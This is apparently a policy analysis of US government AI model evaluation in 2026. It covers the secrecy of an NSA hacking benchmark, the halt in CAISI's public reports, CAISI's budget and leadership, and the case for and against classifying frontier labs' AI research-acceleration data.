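This second argument is weaker than it looks, because participating developers can learn about the threshold. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, whose scores track the NSA's fairly closely, and asks whether four versions of a model meet the threshold. If the answer is no for the versions that scored 40 and 50 on the company's test, and yes for those that scored 55 and 60, the company knows that the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 55 on its own test. The order allows questions about models still under development, and lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers. The large companies that submit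 models most often would therefore learn the most about the threshold, while a small newcomer would know nothing about it.

Developers also have limited reason to avoid designation. It leads only to a request for early access, which they may refuse, and some might welcome it as proof of a model's strength. They would have much more reason to avoid it if the voluntary review became a condition of release in practice. Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become effectively mandatory.

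The arguments for secrecy apply to some parts of the scheme much more than to others.

| Item | Likely harm from publishing it |
|---|---|
| Test tasks and the software flaws they use | High: attackers could use the flaws, and developers could train on the tasks |
| The exact passing score | Moderate: developers could aim just below it |
| A description in words of what a covered model can do | Low |
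| Names of covered models | Low for released models, higher for models the public does not know about |
| Rules on access, storage and the choice of partners | Very low |

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* takes roughly the same position on secrecy. It accepts withholding details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. A published definition could state, for example, that a covered model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. An attacker would gain almost nothing from this, and a developer could judge roughly whether its own model met the definition. The agencies could keep the tasks and the exact score classified, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic indicators without the nuclear secrets behind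 them.

Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers another defense of the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no important safety verdict to hide. On this view, the framework is useful mainly because it gives the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and defense and would stay private anyway.

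That fits the order's text fairly well, since Trump promised defenders early access without promising the public a safety certificate. But it also means that a company's statement that the government has reviewed its model should not reassure anyone, because the review may have shown only that the model is very good at hacking.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

Hickok mainly objects to putting these decisions inside an intelligence agency whose culture depends on secrecy. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers and small companies cannot learn how the NSA set the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. Some developers may not even learn their own results if their staff lack clearances. She also doubts that foreign governments will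 trust the NSA to certify American AI systems for their use, given that its main business is gathering intelligence. She saw the same attitude to secrecy when the administration reportedly asked the center, days after the order, to stop issuing public reports.

Hickok goes too far when she writes that nobody can obtain information about the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. The order does not suspend the Freedom of Information Act or the courts' power to review a classification. A court would probably defer to the NSA on a description of secret hacking tasks, so her point holds in practice for the test itself, but it is much weaker for the unclassified rules around the test.

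Her comparison of the order with drug approval, vehicle safety rules and environmental permits is stronger. In those fields, the government also evaluates private products, but it does so with some combination of published criteria, public comment on proposed rules, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. A company that fails can see which rule it broke, whereas a developer under the order may not know the threshold or why its model exceeded it, which makes the decision hard to contest.

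The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party with the right expertise can catch mistakes. The paper simplifies somewhat, since Trump told three departments to develop the benchmark together. But the NSA knows far more about hacking than the Treasury does and will probably dominate the work, so the paper's description is likely accurate in practice.

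Combining the two roles is not unusual. The Food and Drug Administration writes many of the standards for medicines and also decides whether a medicine meets them. Companies can accept this because they can read the standards and take the agency to court. The combination is much more troubling when the standard is also secret, because a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

Mistakes in such tests are quite likely. In 2024, for example, an early version of o1 had trouble with the testers' tools. If the NSA's software had an undetected fault of that kind, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and nobody outside a small group with security clearance could suspect a problem.

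The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private non-profit organizations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

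This would be a real improvement on having no second opinion. The centers could rerun the NSA's tests, look for faulty tasks and question the threshold without releasing secrets. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already work under contract to the Defense Department. Time may be the harder problem, since the whole review can last at most 30 days. The centers could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and then examining only the doubtful cases.

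Their weakness is that they would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four and includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center. An assessor in that position could be trusted to find a programming error, but might hesitate to report that its sponsor had set the threshold to suit its own operations.

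The federation's model for the arrangement is FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services. In both, independent assessors do the examining and federal officials decide. FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can check an assessor's findings against them, but an AI company could not do that with a classified benchmark. Outside audits are becoming more accepted in the industry, and on September 29 the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Those commitments do not address the quality of the government's tests.

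The federation's other proposal, which would be easier to carry out, is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital network or a software company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in a complaint. NIST could publish them without revealing any test questions. The criteria would also make it harder for officials to favor political friends, a danger that critics on both the left and the right have raised.

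## The halt in the center's public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order that created the NSA's classified benchmark, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The center seems to have continued testing. The administration has not publicly explained the instruction, and NIST has published two assessments since.

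### The instruction of June 2026

The Journal's article, which Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They wanted the center to hold back its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The article gives no date for the instruction, but officials probably issued it in the week after Trump signed the order on June 2.

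The same unnamed people said that White House officials had told the center to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while the order was being prepared. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the Commerce Department had removed the material in May without explanation. The announcement is now on NIST's site, so any removal was temporary.

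According to the Journal, the order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. White House advisers including the investor David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. The dispute the Journal describes was about who should test models and how much, and nobody in the article argues that a published assessment had damaged national security.

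OpenAI sided with the center. It had discussed the center's importance with officials, and a week earlier it had called for the center to get more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. It had worked with the center since 2024, and security officials might judge a model too risky and delay its release.

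A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Members of Congress who later complained about the halt cited the Journal's article, so their letters aren't independent evidence. NIST's publications since June are a better check.

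### What the center had been publishing

After the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, the center's best-known assessments were of Chinese models. It published one on DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025. It then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, though less capable than the leading American ones. On May 1, 2026, five weeks before the Journal's article, the center published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

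The fullest example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which builds on the tests in the first DeepSeek report. CAISI staff downloaded the model's weights and ran them on the center's own cloud servers. To check the setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's reported results. They accessed the American models through cloud services, and for the capability tests they used versions without the outer layer of safeguards.

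The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
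| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test whose problems a model may have seen in training. It was 19 points behind on PortBench, which the center wrote and keeps private. On its own uncontaminated software test, the center concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6, a gap that a buyer relying on Z.ai's figures would have missed.

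To combine the tests into one measure, the center borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The center's staff fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and set the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On a separate scale for hacking, it was near Opus 4.6, from February.

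A reader can therefore estimate how far behind Chinese developers are and see how the center arrived at its answer. The center kept the tasks in several of its own tests private but published a description of each test and the scores.

### The reports that appeared anyway

The center finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8. CAISI (2026) gives July 17 as the release date, more than five weeks after the Journal reported the halt. On July 23 the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. They updated the assessment on August 12.

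UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, which is running code of its choice on the target. The American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

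In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) made the broader claim that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad for the summer and may also be wrong for the autumn. By mid-November, NIST listed new guidance from the center, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title and the center's new name show that the guidance came after Trump's renaming order of September 29. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, so the guidance probably appeared between then and mid-November. Guidance on handling incidents is not a model assessment, so it doesn't conflict with the halt as the Journal described it.

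Both exceptions are about Chinese models, which suggests that the halt applied mainly to reports on American ones. But the GLM-5.2 report also gives scores, including hacking scores, for the American models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. NIST released these while other agencies were designing a classified test of the same kind of ability, so evidently someone in the government still thought that a few such scores could be public.

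The August version of the Kimi K3 assessment gives less detail about the American models. It provides only averages for an unnamed group and the fact that four publicly released models with private weights had completed the network attack, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts. Officials may have asked for less detail after the GLM-5.2 report. The British institute may also have had its own agreements with the developers, or the authors may have wanted a short preliminary report.

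Reports on American models were already scarce before the halt in June 2026. The center's last full report on one appears to be the o1 report of December 2024, although it continued to test them. The halt therefore made official the center's usual practice of not reporting on American models, though it had still included them as comparisons.

Some information about Chinese models is missing too. The 2025 Action Plan told the center to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking but has no section on propaganda. The center may have tested for propaganda and withheld the results, or it may not have tested for it.

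Officials reportedly wanted the halt to last while the agencies carried out the order, and on August 3 the White House declared the resulting framework final. If the halt was temporary, it should arguably have ended then. But both known exceptions date from July, and the center seems to have published no new model assessment since. In late November the news section of the center's page at NIST still featured GLM-5.2.

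### Withholding a report without classifying it

No public evidence shows that anyone classified the center's assessments. An order not to publish is an ordinary management decision that a superior can give or reverse by telephone. It does not classify the reports, so staff without security clearances can still work on them, and the center can discuss them with a developer or a congressional office as far as its confidentiality promises allow.

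A member of the public can also request a finished assessment under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 would apply only if an official classified the report after the request arrived, and Exemptions 4 and 5 are a poor fit for the center's own final scores.

In other ways an informal halt gives the public less protection than classification would. The classification rules require an official to identify damage and set an end date, but an official who tells a unit not to publish has to do neither, so outsiders cannot see who made the decision or when it will end. The act also covers only records that exist, so if the center's staff stop writing full reports because nobody will publish them, there will be less to request.

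A request can also take a long time. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for key documents about the administration's testing framework. Around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined to produce them, despite an agreement the two sides had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Someone seeking the center's unpublished assessments might well face a similar dispute.

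### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA should have a larger role in cybersecurity, but argued that open findings help outside researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after his letter, although nothing shows that the letter was the reason.

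On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, mainly about the suspension of Anthropic's models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, on how the government decides to restrict a model (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked what the center, the NSA and other agencies each do, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, but they did not raise the halt in publication.

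Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, did so ten days later. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, he complained chiefly that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He also asked for the specific reasons officials had blocked the center's assessments, removed the material about its agreements and changed its directors. His last question was whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all.

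Khanna wanted a reply by September 1. It is unclear whether Lutnick sent one, and no answer to any of the three letters appears to be public. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

### Directors and money

The center could do little to resist an instruction from the White House, partly because it lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director after four days. The Journal reported that the White House had asked him to resign, and that some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

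His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20, three days after the GLM-5.2 report came out. Khanna said Fall was also ousted, but a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. According to Quartz (2026), the department did not say why he left. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as the center's acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by November 8.

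Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. In an appeal for more money, members of the House put the agency's latest appropriation at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The center's share was $10 million, about half a percent of the total. The center had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the models it tests had become much more capable.

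Transformer puts the center's actual funds for 2026 at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund to be spent over two years. The British institute has more than three times the center's staff and, by that estimate, almost six times its money. The British institute is also more visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the center found.

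In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the center in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. Kratsios told the committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because skilled testers can earn far more in the private sector. Such a law would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not require the center to publish anything unless Congress added that duty.

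### The Super Intelligence Force and the line to the White House

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the group reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, and Trump apparently did not explain in the announcement how the center fits in.

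A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the article does not identify the office. Their account fits the earlier report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center, though that report also leaves the practical arrangements unclear.

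Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, criticized the choice of Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to lead the Force. He argued that with this choice the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

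Others think closer ties could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June offer some support for this view. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension and that Fall was briefed on the model's technical capabilities. It also reports that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Wiles, Bessent and other senior figures made that decision. If the center's staff had reported directly to the White House, its results might at least have reached them sooner.

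The center has no legal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Because it has no founding statute, its freedom to publish has always depended on superiors who answer to the president. A new reporting line would matter mainly because the testers would report more directly to people with a political interest in the results.

The evidence so far supports the critics on publication. The reported halt is the clearest known case of the White House intervening in the center's work, and Cairncross appears in both that report and the one about managing the center. A government decision that visibly relied on the center's findings, or a larger White House budget request, would be evidence of greater influence, but neither has come to light. Both readings could still be true, because officials could pay more attention to the center's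 results while letting the public see fewer of them. By early December, the administration did not appear to have announced a permanent director or an end to the halt.

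## What classification would protect in data on AI acceleration

Officials reportedly told the center to hold back its assessments of finished models. Acceleration data concern how quickly a company develops its next model, and no public record shows that the center or any security agency collects such data. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the May 2026 agreements without mentioning company research records. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking. Officials may be gathering acceleration data quietly, perhaps through the security partnerships that Memorandum 11 called for. But the most detailed outside look at such data so far came from METR, the non-profit that measures AI capabilities, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

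### A hypothetical report

A developer that chose to send the center a report on its own acceleration could start with the kinds of figures that companies already publish.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic calculated these figures from Slack messages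 and other internal records.

The work Claude doesn't do limits how much a share like this speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint when Claude was writing most of the company's code.

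OpenAI has published a looser measure. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company wrote that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI claims "strong progress" towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

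The developer could then add items that no company publishes. One is how it splits its computing power between research and products. Anthropic has released only a related figure, for one week in July, when safety work took about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research, and about 12% where AI was driving the research. Another is the developer's algorithmic gains, meaning how much less computing power it needs each year for the same result. It might even describe the methods behind those gains.

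Two questions matter for each item: whether it would help a rival build AI faster, and whether it warns of an approaching intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI that does AI research improves itself faster and faster, because each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. This definition follows *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). The ratings below are rough judgments.

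| Item | Published? | Help to a rival | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Yes, by Anthropic | Very little | High, if the trend continues |
| Arrival of a "research intern" | Yes, by OpenAI | Very little | Moderate, since the term is loose |
| Overall pace compared with an earlier period | An estimate for Anthropic, by METR | Very little | High |
| Computing power for research and for products | No | Some, because it reveals strategy | Moderate |
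| Size of algorithmic gains | No | Some, because it shows how much there is to find | High |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | No | Considerable | High |
| Methods behind the gains | No | Very high | Very little |

The methods are the most valuable item to a thief, and someone watching for an explosion hardly needs them. A little mathematics shows why. Let *R* be all the research a company has done so far and *S* the efficiency of its software, and suppose that *S* grows in proportion to *R*ʳ. The number *r* is then how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research rises in proportion to *S*:

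d*R*/d*t* ∝ *S* ∝ *R*ʳ

Dividing by *R* gives a growth rate proportional to *R*ʳ⁻¹, so growth keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. A company whose total research has quadrupled while its software has become eight times as efficient has an *r* of 1.5, because efficiency doubled three times while research doubled twice. If efficiency had doubled only once, *r* would be 0.5.

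The formula leaves out a lot, including experiments that have to wait for chips, so an *r* above 1 would not prove that an explosion was coming. But an official could estimate *r* from two series of numbers without learning any methods.

### What would help a rival

Anthropic had to make similar judgments in autumn 2026, when it decided what METR could publish. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

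Anthropic left that conclusion in, along with the benchmark trend and the months in which three unreleased models finished training. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

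Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an exact account of what drives the speedup was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

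His argument is convincing for methods and fairly convincing for bottlenecks. A company that learns its rival has solved a shortage of training data, for example, knows the problem can be solved and may put more people on it. Knowing the size of a rival's gain can help similarly, but less. OpenAI hid the detailed reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model. OpenAI's announcement that longer reasoning gave better answers may have led DeepSeek to try this approach, although DeepSeek may already have been working on it.

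The case for classifying the overall pace of AI acceleration is very weak. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

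The public sentence was therefore defensible, but readers would infer less acceleration from it than from the private figures. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Knowing the figure 1.97 would probably not help a rival build anything faster.

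An official might also argue that if a foreign government learned that American research was speeding up sharply, it might put more money into its own program or try harder to steal American models. This worry is reasonable and might satisfy the legal requirement to identify damage. But METR's estimate of a doubling has been public since November 5, so a similar figure from the center would add little.

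Acceleration data would therefore help a rival mainly if it revealed methods, and to some extent if it revealed bottlenecks or algorithmic gains. The center could avoid much of this risk by never asking for the methods.

### Theft from the government and from the company

Classified networks are usually harder to break into than a company's network or an ordinary agency's, partly because officials keep them apart from the public internet. Ordinary federal networks have a poor security record. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2020 Russian intelligence used a tampered update of SolarWinds' network software to get into at least nine agencies, including the Commerce Department, which houses the center. In 2023 hackers based in China got into the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

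Some of the best-known leaks from classified systems came from people with clearances. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a huge number of documents in 2013, and Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave WikiLeaks details of the agency's hacking tools. Stronger security against outsiders does little to stop leaks by people with authorized access.

The larger difficulty is that the originals stay at the company, where researchers use them every day. A measure like Anthropic's draws on Slack messages that many employees can read. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum in early 2023. A spy who wants acceleration data can try to steal it from the company in the same way, without needing the government's copy.

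To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that each year a spy has a 10% chance of stealing the data from the company, 5% from an ordinary agency and 1% from a classified system, and that success in one place does not change the chances elsewhere.

| Where copies exist | Chance that the spy gets the data |
|---|---|
| Company only | 10% |
| Company and ordinary agency | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% |
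| Company and classified system | 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9% |

Classification removes most of the risk that the government's copy adds, but only better security at the company can bring the total risk below the company's own 10%. Memorandum 11 offers companies help with security, and they could accept it without classifying any of their figures.

The calculation changes when the government collects data from several companies in one place. The Congressional Research Service's warning about targets concerned model details, but it applies at least as well here. With the same invented numbers, a spy who wanted all five developers' data would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing it company by company, but a 1 in 100 chance of stealing it from a single classified store. The true gap is smaller because real break-ins are not independent, since one flaw in widely used software can expose several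 companies at once. But a store that shows every developer's bottlenecks side by side would also attract far more effort than any one company's files, so the chance of a successful theft would probably be higher than 1%.

### Sharing and publishing

A company might tell officials more if it knew that no journalist could get the data and that a leaker would risk a long prison sentence. Even METR did not receive everything it wanted. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes passages of the assessment saying that Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it was too sensitive, and kept some topics out of the interviews. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic also dropped, partway through, a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The hypothetical report has a similar item on computing power, so a more secret channel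 might produce new information.

But METR received a lot of information without any classification. Its staff conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, measures of training compute, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. With the efficiency and headcount data, they could at least attempt an estimate like *r*, which the public cannot. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, alongside Anthropic, in an earlier pilot on the risks of AI agents inside companies. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had cut nothing important to its conclusions.

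In the later assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. That right probably reassured the company more than a criminal statute would have. Under classification, an official would decide what happened to the government's copy, and a company could do little if it disagreed.

Companies may also fear the government more than they fear leaks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without publishing its reasons. A developer that told the same department its research pace had tripled might give officials a reason to act again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a slower industry and might accept that risk. Other companies may send no data, or choose whichever measure makes them look slow.

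A classified channel could also reduce what companies publish. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly. If it could send them to a classified office instead, it could stop publishing and tell anyone who asked that the government has the numbers. A company that also asked for classification, as defense contractors can, would keep the figures from its investors too, because Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 0-6 keeps classified documents out of company filings. This would have mattered to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

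### Comparison with other countries

Intelligence officers may have nonpublic information about a Chinese laboratory, which they can compare with American figures only in a classified environment. This is probably the best reason to involve the security agencies. A doubling of Anthropic's pace would mean something very different if Chinese developers were speeding up too. The center's public reports compare models that anyone can download, so they miss models that a laboratory uses only internally.

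However, this comparison doesn't require classifying the American figures. A cleared analyst can use an unclassified number in a classified room. The finished comparison will be secret because it contains foreign intelligence, but the company's figure can remain an ordinary business secret or a published fact.

The comparison would also be hard to do well, even with good intelligence. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Experts with inside access cannot settle which explanation is right for American companies, so an analyst with a few intercepted documents about a foreign company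 will struggle.

Reports from employees are also hard to use. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. An official who took the staff estimate at face value would badly overestimate American progress. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had concluded that another survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

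The work needs specialists, who would need clearances. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks, for one company. Covering five developers twice a year at that rate would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full time. These people would be hard to find because they must understand frontier research and pass an investigation that often lasts months, and the companies they study want to hire them. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it.

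Classification could also make it harder for a cleared team to consult the company's researchers. METR relied heavily on two Anthropic employees who knew the measurements best, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details. A cleared team would need similar conversations, but normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, and AI companies employ many people from abroad. The person who best understood a figure might have to leave once the discussion turned to classified comparisons.

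### Calculating without handing over the records

The center's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined offers another way to limit disclosure, by giving the government a result without the records behind it. NIST described the research as a way to measure AI systems rigorously when data, models or tests must stay confidential, including for national-security reasons.

In the simplest use of PySyft, OpenMined's software, the company has to approve the center's code before it runs, which protects the data but reveals the test. To hide both, the parties can use an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A typical calculation goes like this:

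1. The parties agree on a program and on who will receive which output.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of it. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved, a step called attestation.
3. Each party encrypts its own material so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it in.
4. The enclave decrypts the material, runs the program and releases only the agreed output.

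OpenMined and several partners used this approach on a commercial model in August 2026, without the center's involvement. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) compared the arrangement to an exam whose questions the student must not see in advance.

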